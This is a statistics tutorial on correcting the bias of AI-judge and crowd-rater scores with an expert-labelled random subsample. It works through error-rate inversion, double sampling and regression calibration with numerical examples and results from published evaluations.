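# Correcting biased AI judges and crowd raters with an expert-labelled subsample

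## Background: a cheap rater, a trusted rater and a random subsample

Many studies need a judgement about each of several thousand items, such as whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, whether a summary is accurate, or which of two replies a reader would prefer. Experts can give trusted judgements, but their time is scarce and expensive. Researchers therefore often use crowd workers or an AI judge, a large language model that grades each item according to written instructions. These raters cost little per item, but they make errors, usually in the same direction. A judge that is too lenient with the first hundred answers will tend to be too lenient with the next ten thousand, so its average score stays too high however many answers it grades.

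Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long corrected for this kind of bias by having experts label a random subsample of the items that the cheap rater labels. The analyst compares the two labels on each of these items to estimate the size and direction of the cheap rater's error, then uses that estimate to correct the average over the whole set. The margin of error for the corrected average reflects the uncertainty from both sets of labels.

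The expert label, Y, which many fields call the gold standard, defines what the study is trying to measure. The cheap label, S, comes from the AI judge or crowd rater. The pool is the N items that all have a cheap label, and the expert subsample is the n of them that experts also label. The true rate, θ, is the average expert label over the whole pool, which can be known exactly only if experts label every item.

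### A judge that is right 82% of the time

Suppose an AI judge marks each of N = 10,000 answers as acceptable (1) or not (0). Experts would accept 6,000 of the answers if they read them all, so θ = 0.60. The judge accepts 90% of the truly acceptable answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the truly unacceptable ones (its specificity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as its main illustration. On average, the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 answers are as follows.

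| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts would accept | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Experts would reject | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 66% of the answers when it should pass 60%. In general,

expected judge rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value and the truth. For the raw judge rate, the bias equals the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly rejects:

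bias = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity) = 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06.

Ordinary error bars do not reveal this bias, because they measure only an estimate's spread around its own average over repeated samples. The variance measures that spread, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For a rate p over N items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which here is √(0.66 × 0.34/10,000) = 0.0047. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If we treat the 10,000 answers as a draw from a larger stream of similar ones, the interval for the judge's rate is about 0.651 to 0.669. The true value, 0.60, is more than twelve standard errors below the estimate.

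Judging more answers makes the wrong figure look more certain. With 100,000 answers the interval narrows to 0.657–0.663, and with a million to 0.659–0.661. Lee and colleagues simulated their version with 1,000 judged answers, 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1. The naive interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of those rates.

Because the judge is biased, the average of its 10,000 labels is only about as accurate as the average of 67 randomly sampled expert labels. Both have a root-mean-square error of about 0.060, a measure that combines bias and variance into one typical distance from the truth. The experts' average is unbiased but noisy. Even with 500 expert labels, its standard error is 0.022, almost five times the judge's. Combining the two raters aims to keep the estimate unbiased while gaining some of the precision of the much larger cheap sample.

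The bias also changes with the true rate, so no fixed discount will correct a judge's scores. The two kinds of error cancel when θ equals (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)), which is 0.75 for this judge. The judge overestimates the true rate below that point and underestimates it above. For example, it would report a rate of 0.48 when the true rate is 0.30, and 0.84 when the true rate is 0.90.

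Rearranging the formula gives an expected judge rate of (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 is Youden's J. A difference in θ is therefore multiplied by J in the expected judge rate. A judge with J = 0 passes the same share of answers whatever their quality, and a perfect judge has J = 1. The judge in the example has J = 0.6, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as six. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, credits the index to Peirce (1884) and Youden (1950) and estimates it for two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The judges graded two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The estimates of J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, so the judge in the example is fairly good by comparison.

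The correlation, ρ, also measures how closely the two labels move together. It ranges from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one, or −1 if the labels move in opposite directions. In the example, the correlation between Y and S is 0.62. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variance in expert labels that the cheap labels explain, here about 0.385. The larger ρ² is, the more expert labels a good correction can save.

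### Why a high agreement score does not correct the estimate

Researchers who use AI judges usually check them by having people label a small set of items and computing how often those labels agree with the judge's. If the agreement looks high, they report the judge's scores for everything. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

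Two papers show the pattern. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 submissions, and the AI judges reached kappas between 0.77 and 0.84 against the experts' combined labels. These kappas were within the range of the experts' agreement with one another, and the paper cites this as support for using the judges to score its benchmark at scale. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, compared an AI judge's ratings of 150 responses with those of two of the paper's authors and concluded from their agreement that the judge's quality was not a significant source of error.

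High agreement does not guarantee low bias. The disagreement rate is the share of answers the judge wrongly passes plus the share it wrongly rejects, while the bias is the first share minus the second. The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 82% of answers, with a kappa of 0.62, and 82% agreement is compatible with any bias from −18 to +18 points. A judge that agreed on only 70% of answers would have no bias if its errors were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong rejections.

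*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about statutes, reports a real case of this bias. Its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers, more than the judge in the example did. But it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%, so it passed 62.1% of answers while the humans passed 72.0%. That is a bias of almost ten points, compared with six in the example. The judge was stricter than the humans about answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. Very high agreement does limit the bias, which cannot exceed one point at 99% agreement, but few judges come near that on hard material.

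An analyst also cannot guess the direction of a judge's bias. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers, in every configuration. ChatGPT wrongly flagged compliant answers more often than it missed violations, also in every configuration. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the cases that did contain violations. Those cases drop out of the average, which skews it in another way.

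Small agreement studies are also too imprecise to show that a bias is negligible. For the judge in the running example, the gap between the expert label and the cheap label has a standard deviation of 0.42 across items. An analyst with 150 double-labelled items could estimate the average gap only to within about 6.7 points either way, and could easily miss a six-point bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* had 50 items for each of its three judged tasks, which would give a margin of nearly twelve points for a judge like the one in the example.

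Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to validating a judge and then discarding the human ratings. Agreement is often measured on a convenience sample whose size nobody has justified, and a single score can hide large differences between types of item. In earlier work on empathic communication that Kim cites, the weighted kappa between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim instead keeps the human ratings as the target of the study and uses the AI ratings as supporting data, so the comparison used to check the judge becomes part of the estimate.

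A related criticism comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with whether a score captures what it should. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates random error, which makes repeated scores inconsistent, from systematic error, which makes them consistently wrong. Repeating a judgement shows how much random error there is but reveals little about systematic error. Researchers have mostly defended AI judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones, but correlation doesn't detect a constant shift either. A judge that scored every answer one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them. The paper adds that the human ratings may themselves be poor, and cites evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain.

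Agreement scores remain useful for choosing between judges and for spotting a useless one. Anyone who has paid experts to label 150 random items can also use those labels to correct for the judge's bias and to estimate how uncertain the correction is.

### Labels from the pool and labels from elsewhere

In epidemiology, a validation study compares a cheap measure with a gold standard. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) describes these studies as an important way to understand and reduce bias from mismeasurement, though still rare in the field. In internal validation, experts label some of the items under evaluation. In external validation, the items with both cheap and expert labels come from another source, such as last year's test set, a public benchmark or another company's product.

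External labels are attractive because they may already exist, but the judge's errors on them may not match its errors in the pool, even if the judge itself has not changed. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, but the external labels come from a harder set of answers with a true rate of 0.30. The judge's rate on that set is 0.48, an overstatement of 18 points. Subtracting 18 points from the judge's rate of 0.66 in the pool gives 0.48. The pool's true rate is 0.60, so the correction increases the error from 6 points to 12.

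The share of passed answers that are truly acceptable also differs, from 82% in the pool to 56% in the harder set. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, by construction. Lee and colleagues build on the fact that a judge's error rates carry over from one set to another, even when the true rates differ, if its behaviour depends only on whether an answer is truly acceptable. In their simulations, a correction based on error rates stayed unbiased under such a shift, while corrections based on the average gap or on the share of passed answers that are truly acceptable did not. The condition is strong, because a judge that is fooled by length or fluent style will have different error rates on a set of longer or more fluent answers.

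Medical statisticians call the same problem transportability. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) shows that reweighting an external sample to resemble the study population can reduce the resulting bias, but suggests that internal samples may still be preferable when they are available. For this reason, *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, which deals with mismeasured medical endpoints, relies on a random internal sample.

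An internal subsample also needs to be selected at random rather than picked by hand. Experts who label the first 300 answers, or the ones that looked interesting, may see an unrepresentative set of the judge's mistakes. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) notes that internal validation samples are often not completely random in practice, which again calls the validity of the correction into question. Items can have different chances of selection, as long as the analyst sets each item's chance, its inclusion probability π, in advance and none is zero. The analysis can then weight the labelled items to account for these probabilities.

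### Double sampling since 1938

The design comes from a problem that the economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Sidney Wilcox put to the statistician Jerzy Neyman at a conference in Washington in April 1937. A government survey of consumer purchases needed long, costly interviews to find out what families spent, but could learn their incomes quickly and cheaply. They wanted to know how large the cheap sample should be relative to the expensive one. Neyman had no answer that day but published one in 1938. In his method, researchers record the incomes of a large random sample of families, group the families by income, and then interview a small random sample from each group about spending. The final estimate weights each group's average spending by that group's share of the large sample.

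Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. *Double sampling* (Hidiroglou, 2002) reserves "two-phase" for designs in which the expensive sample is a subset of the cheap one, as an expert subsample is of its pool. The approach relied on Neyman's 1934 work, which, as *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts, showed that random selection yields valid confidence intervals for a large enough sample "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Such inference is called design-based because its validity comes from the known selection probabilities and requires no model of how the measurements behave.

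In 1970 Tenenbein applied double sampling to yes-or-no labels. He considered an expensive device that classifies every unit correctly and a cheap one that sometimes misclassifies. The cheap device labels N units, and the accurate one labels a subsample of n. Tenenbein derived the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true proportion (the value that makes the observed labels most probable), its large-sample variance, and the split between N and n that makes best use of a budget. The running example poses the same problem, with an AI judge as the cheap device and an expert as the accurate one.

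Medical researchers now use the design to audit health records, which contain mistakes that only a manual review can find. Lumley and Chen (2022), in *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling*, describe a study of asthma and obesity in 10,335 children. Reviewers checked 996 records by hand, choosing them in six waves so that early results could guide later selection.

Three families of correction use the double-labelled items differently. Error-rate inversion, also known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, puts them into the formula for the expected judge rate and solves for θ. Regression calibration uses the subsample to learn to predict expert labels from cheap ones, then averages the predictions over the pool. The design-based difference and regression estimators, known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference, take the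 average cheap label and add the mean gap between expert and cheap labels in the subsample. Some versions first multiply the cheap labels by a fitted weight.

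## Inverting the judge's error rates

The expected judge rate is (1 − specificity) + J × θ, so anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve for the true rate:

estimated θ = (cheap rate + specificity − 1) / J.

In the running example the judge passes 66% of the answers, and (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60, which is the true rate. The numerator is the pass rate minus the 30% of answers that the judge would pass even if none were acceptable. The remaining 0.36 is the true rate multiplied by J, so dividing by J recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where a clinic knows what share of people tested positive and wants the share who have the disease.

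In practice the analyst has to estimate the error rates from the expert subsample. Suppose experts label 300 random answers from the pool and accept 180 of them. If the judge passed 162 of those 180 and rejected 84 of the other 120, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 0.70, and the corrected rate is again 0.60. Another 300 answers would give slightly different error rates and so a different corrected rate.

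### What dividing by J costs

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the variance that Rogan and Gladen derived. Let p be the cheap rate, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of truly acceptable and truly unacceptable answers in the subsample. Then

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J².

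The three terms in the bracket are the uncertainty from the pool, from the specificity and from the sensitivity. Their values for the running example follow.

| Source | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000 | 0.000022 | 5% |
| Specificity | 0.40² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 120 | 0.000280 | 58% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 180 | 0.000180 | 37% |
| Total | | 0.000482 | 100% |

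The square root of the total is 0.022. Dividing by J = 0.6 raises the standard error to 0.037, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.67.

The 300 expert labels alone give a more precise estimate, 180/300 = 0.60 with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/300) = 0.028. The corrected estimate is only as precise as 179 expert labels alone, so the correction removes the judge's bias but loses the precision of 121 labels. Having the judge label more answers would hardly help, because the pool contributes little of the variance. Even with an unlimited pool, the standard error would be 0.036.

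Inversion wastes information because it uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In a random subsample, the share of answers that the experts accept is itself an unbiased estimate of the true rate, and inversion ignores it. If the labels come from another data set with a different true rate, that share is a poor estimate of the pool's true rate, so the analyst loses nothing by ignoring it. Inversion is therefore better suited to external labels, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both data sets.

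The corrected estimate is still more accurate than the raw judge rate, whose typical error in this example is 0.060. With fewer than about 110 expert labels, though, the corrected estimate is less accurate, because the noise in the correction outweighs the bias it removes. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis in which Greiner found the same reversal in epidemiology.

When the true rate is low, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. An external validation study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The validation study included 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, and estimating the specificity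 from those 32 contributes about four-fifths of the variance.

### The adjusted interval and the split of labels

Plugging estimates into the variance formula works badly when the subsample is small. If the judge passes all ten truly acceptable answers in a subsample, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the estimated variance of that figure is zero. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel devised in 2014. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar adjustment to the pool, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. Ten out of ten becomes 11 out of 12, so the estimated variance is no longer zero. Any part of the interval outside 0 to 1 is cut off. With 300 labels, the adjustment barely changes the interval in the running example, which is 0.527 to 0.672 with it and 0.528 to 0.672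 without it.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in the simulations described earlier, with 200 expert labels split equally between truly acceptable and truly unacceptable answers. The interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of the runs, whatever that rate was.

They also propose a better split than half and half. The analyst first collects a pilot of, say, ten answers of each kind and estimates the ratio κ = (1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity). The remaining labels should then bring the totals close to

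n₀/n₁ = (1/p − 1) × √κ.

The rule assigns more labels to the kind of answer that contributes more uncertainty, and it is an approximation for judges with error rates near zero. In the running example κ is 3, so the rule assigns about 141 labels to unacceptable answers and 159 to acceptable ones, compared with 120 and 180 in a random draw. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.0366 to 0.0359.

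It is not obvious how to follow this rule, because nobody knows which answers are truly acceptable until the experts have labelled them. Lee and colleagues say that the mix of labels "can sometimes be influenced through sampling strategies". An analyst can choose from an existing bank of labelled answers, or build answers whose status is known, for example by inserting errors into correct ones. However, the judge may respond differently to artificial errors than to natural ones. The analyst could also have experts label random answers until both quotas are full. That would take about 350 labels in the running example, and it would then be better to keep them all than to discard the surplus.

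Choosing answers for expert labelling by the judge's verdict biases the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the analyst corrects for it. Suppose the experts label 150 answers that the judge passed and 150 that it rejected. This over-represents the rejected answers, so the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.82 instead of 0.90 and 0.70. The formula then estimates the true rate as 0.75, which is further from the actual 0.60 than the raw judge rate was. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its known chance of selection corrects the estimates.

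Lee and colleagues say that about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 in one setting, where the judge passes 30% of an unlimited pool, its estimated sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7, and the labels are split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable answers. This case is favourable because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 would pass 30% of the answers even if none were acceptable, so the estimate is 0 and the interval is cut off there. The figure of 200 also looks optimistic, since with those values the interval formula gives a width of 0.13 at 200 labels and takes about 360 to get below 0.1. In the running example, where the true rate is 0.60, an interval that narrow needs expert labels on about 650 randomly chosen answers with the judge, or about 370 without it.

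### Chatbot Arena and the break-even point

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous chatbots' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They treated the votes as the expert labels and estimated the win rates of six models from 2023 against randomly chosen opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 repetitions, they used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to test the result. The judge's uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

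| Model | 95% intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 0.193 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 0.262 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 0.256 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.210 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 0.267 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 0.178 |

The intervals are valid, though for two models they are somewhat wider than necessary. Their widths of 0.18 to 0.27 give margins of 9 to 13 points either way, which are too large to distinguish models of similar quality.

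Would the votes have done better without the judge? Lee and colleagues work out when inversion beats the same number of expert labels used alone, assuming an unlimited pool and a large random subsample. It does so if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × specificity(1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)] / J².

In the running example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.38, so the judge falls well short of the condition. Equivalently, inversion improves on the expert labels alone only when ρ² is above one half, because the variance after inversion is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of the expert labels alone. The judge's ρ² is 0.385.

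If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 0.854 for inversion to be the better method at any true rate. At exactly 0.854, it breaks even only when the true rate is 0.5. When both are 0.9, inversion is better for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. The judge therefore has to be more accurate when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad.

Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale, using Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close, and more capable judges released since may meet it. But voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can predict a single vote. The result also depends on the task, since GPT-4.1-mini already met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies.

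### Weak judges and impossible estimates

The penalty grows quickly as the judge gets worse. The table shows the standard error for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, again with a true rate of 0.60, a pool of 10,000 and 300 random expert labels. The expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.028 in every row.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Standard error after inversion |
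|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.023 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.039 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.292 |

At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and more data would not help. A judge with a negative J is still informative if its labels are reversed, and Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula still works for it. The correction becomes unreliable when the analyst cannot tell whether J is positive or negative. In the last row of the table, J is 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimate of J could easily be near zero or negative. The corrected rate would then be enormous or have the wrong sign, and the standard error in the table is no longer reliable.

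Real judges can be this weak. Fiedler's lowest estimate of J in biology, 0.09, had a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval beside any corrected score, and treating every estimate more cautiously when J is low.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied inversion to newer Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and their estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, a random tenth of which served as expert labels. The 90% intervals contained the true win rate every time, but only because they covered most of the possible range, with average widths between 0.76 and 0.96.

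Inversion can also produce an estimate below 0 or above 1. If J is positive, the estimate is negative when the judge's raw rate is below 1 − specificity, and exceeds 1 when the raw rate is above the sensitivity. For the judge in the running example, only raw rates between 0.30 and 0.90 give an estimate between 0 and 1. A raw rate slightly outside these limits may be due to chance. A rate far outside them suggests that the error rates are wrong for this pool, perhaps because they were estimated on a different kind of data.

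Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with 0. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this after using a judge to identify which of 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge had an estimated specificity of 0.968, so any group in which it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar received a corrected rate of 0. To calculate intervals, the study resampled whole papers 10,000 times and redrew the sensitivity and specificity each time. Resampling whole papers accounts for the fact that pairs from the same paper are related.

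The true rate can be above 0 even when the corrected rate is 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that screened conversations in which AI agents handled customers' transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of 0 or less for any specificity, so inversion could not account for any of these defects.

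Ratings with more than two levels need more error rates. Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of the probability of each judge rating given each expert rating, and invert the table. They simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale, with 200 expert labels and a judge that favoured the middle ratings. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to 265. But a six-point scale requires estimating 30 separate error rates, and the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the raw one. Merging rare categories reduces the number of error rates.

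### Putting bounds on the error rates

Tenenbein's maximum-likelihood method avoids the waste in plain inversion by estimating the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together from all the observed labels. It uses the counts of all four combinations of expert and judge label in the expert subsample, and the judge's counts of passes and rejections in the rest of the pool. The share of answers that the experts accept therefore helps estimate the true rate. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that the precision of this estimate (one divided by its variance) is the precision of inversion plus the precision of the expert labels alone. In the running example, the standard error falls to 0.022. In large samples, the method is as precise as the best-tuned form of prediction-powered inference.

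*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates. If those rates were known exactly, the paper's formula would give a standard error of 0.008 in the running example, about a third of what ordinary maximum likelihood achieves. But an analyst who fixed the specificity at 0.75 when it was really 0.70 would overestimate the true rate by about three points, and more labels from the judge would not remove the error.

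Shen and colleagues therefore use a range for each rate. They start from a flat prior, which treats every possible error rate as equally likely, and use the expert labels to calculate a range with a 75% probability of containing the rate. For the judge in the running example, the ranges would be roughly 0.87 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.65 to 0.74 for specificity. The method then finds the most probable true rate that is consistent with both ranges. The ranges narrow as the number of expert labels grows.

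They tested the method on two collections of text with human labels. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often the chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies. The bounded method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without bounds or grouping, and helped most when expert labels were scarce. Adding about 30 labels to an existing 300 would give a similar 9% reduction. A second version divides the items into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It calculates confidence from the judge's logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. This version reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF.

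These gains involve some bias. In large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood is already as precise as an estimator can be, so bounds calculated from the same labels can help only in small samples or by adding some bias in exchange for lower variance. Two ranges that each have a 75% probability of containing the right value will both be right only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values for the error rates but not ranges estimated from the data, so the evidence for the ranges comes from experiments. The method handles only yes-or-no labels, and it assumes that the expert-labelled items and the pool are random draws from the same source, with the same error rates in both.

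## Regression calibration: predicting the expert's label from the judge's

Regression calibration estimates the probability that experts would accept an answer given the judge's verdict, whereas sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's verdict given the expert's label. The analyst estimates this probability for each verdict from the expert subsample, uses it as the expected expert label for every answer in the pool, and averages. In the running example, experts accept 0.818 of the answers that the judge passes and 0.176 of those it rejects. The judge passes 66% of the pool and rejects 34%, so the estimate is 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.60, which matches the true rate.

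### Origins in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use the method mainly for mismeasured explanatory variables. In *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a study of 16,415 Hispanic and Latino people in the United States, asking whether those who consume more potassium have less hypertension. Participants recalled what they had eaten, which is an unreliable guide to potassium intake. A subgroup also gave 24-hour urine samples, which measure intake without systematic error. The analysts used the subgroup to learn how to predict true intake from reported intake and other characteristics, such as age and body mass index, and then used predicted intake for everyone in the hypertension model.

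The predicted intake is still wrong for most individuals, but among people with the same prediction, average true intake equals the prediction. This kind of error, called Berkson error, does not bias the estimated association in a linear model, provided that misreporting is unrelated to the outcome given true intake and the other variables. In logistic models, such as the one for hypertension, some bias usually remains.

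An AI judge's label is a mismeasured outcome, which is a different case. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, a paper on a software package for measurement error, explain that purely random error in an outcome does not bias a linear regression, while systematic error does. Their package corrects outcomes by estimating how the measurement depends on the truth and then undoing it, much as error-rate inversion does. Regression calibration nevertheless suits an average outcome, because of a basic identity:

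E[Y] = E[ E[Y | S] ].

If we replace each item's judge label with the average expert label among all items in the pool that share that judge label, the overall average equals the average expert label. This is true whatever errors the judge makes, so expert labels on a random subsample of the pool are enough for the method to work for the overall average.

Comparisons within the pool need more care. In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn that regression calibration traditionally assumes non-differential error even when the validation data are internal. Boe and colleagues say the calibration and the final analysis should include the same variables. When they left dietary supplement use out of the hypertension model but kept it in the calibration, the odds ratio for a 20% increase in potassium moved from 0.76 to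 0.90 and was no longer statistically significant. Likewise, an analyst who wants separate rates for English and Hindi answers should include language in the calibration. Otherwise, any extra leniency towards Hindi answers will bias the comparison.

### Fitting, predicting and propagating the uncertainty

*Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a review of environmental epidemiology, describes three steps: estimate the calibration function, use its predictions in place of the true values, and adjust the variance to account for that estimation. Of the 300 expert-labelled answers in the running example, the judge passed 198 and rejected 102. Experts accepted 162 of the answers it passed (162/198 = 0.818) and 18 of those it rejected (18/102 = 0.176).

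Both shares are estimates, and they account for nearly all the uncertainty in the result. Let m₁ and m₀ be the shares that experts accept among passed and rejected answers, and let n₁ and n₀ now be the numbers of passed and rejected answers in the subsample. With p as the judge's pass rate,

variance = p²m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ + (1 − p)²m₀(1 − m₀)/n₀ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²/N.

The three terms are 0.000327, 0.000165 and 0.000009, so the standard error is 0.022, compared with 0.037 for inversion and 0.028 for the 300 expert labels alone. For yes-or-no labels, the calibrated estimate is Tenenbein's maximum-likelihood estimate, written in terms of the judge's pass rate and these two shares.

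An analyst who treated the predictions as exact would count only the last term and get a standard error of 0.003. The 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about a fifth of the time. The mistake matters less in some other settings. In the potassium study, ignoring the uncertainty of the calibration made the standard error only 11% too small. Boe and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data, generally at least 1,000 times. Here, the analyst would resample the 300 labelled answers and the 9,700 unlabelled ones separately, then refit the shares and recalculate the average each time.

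The method also works well with weak judges. If J is 0, experts accept the same share of the answers the judge passed as of those it rejected, so the estimate is roughly the average expert label. But the shares experts accept change with the true rate. Applying the shares from the harder set described earlier, 0.56 and 0.06, to the running example would give an estimate of 0.39 instead of 0.60.

The predictions must also stay as fractions. Rounding 0.818 up to 1 and 0.176 down to 0 would restore the judge's original labels and its biased rate of 0.66. Dalen, Buonaccorsi and colleagues (2006), in *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure*, caution against a similar shortcut in epidemiology, predicting a continuous exposure and then dividing it into categories. To estimate the share of answers that experts would score at 8 or above, an analyst should define Y as whether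 the expert scores an answer at 8 or above and predict that directly.

### Scores from 1 to 10

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose a judge scores the same kind of answers from 1 to 10 but never gives less than 6, and experts again accept 180 of 300. The table compares three ways of predicting the expert label.

| Judge's score | Answers in pool | Expert-labelled | Share accepted | Linear fit | Isotonic fit |
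|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2,100 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 3,400 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| 9 | 2,200 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.725 |

The linear fit assumes that each extra point in the judge's score changes the expected label by the same amount. Isotonic regression assumes only that the expected label never falls as the score rises. Where the observed shares do fall, as they do from 8 to 10, it merges the scores and gives them their combined share, 145/200. The most flexible option is to use the observed share at each score.

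The linear fit estimates the true rate at 0.603, and the other two at 0.604. The other two explain about 15% of the variance in the expert labels, compared with 10% for the linear fit, but this lowers the standard error only from 0.027 to 0.026. When the subsample is random, therefore, a poor choice of curve mainly reduces precision, often only slightly.

A straight-line fit loses more precision when the relationship between the judge's ratings and the expert's scores bends sharply. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three possible ratings. The average expert score was 1 for the first rating, 2 for the second, and a value they raised from 3 to 9 for the third. Linear and flexible fits both gave valid intervals after a correction for the fit's average error, but flexible fits gave narrower ones as the relationship became less linear. With averages of 1, 2 and 9, a straight line leaves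 three times as much variance unexplained as a separate average for each rating does.

Expert labels may also be ordered categories, such as poor, fair and good. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments (2025)* uses an ordinal logistic model to predict the probability of each human rating from the judge's rating and from features that may explain systematic differences between the two. The model avoids estimating a separate share for every combination of judge rating and feature. An item's expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

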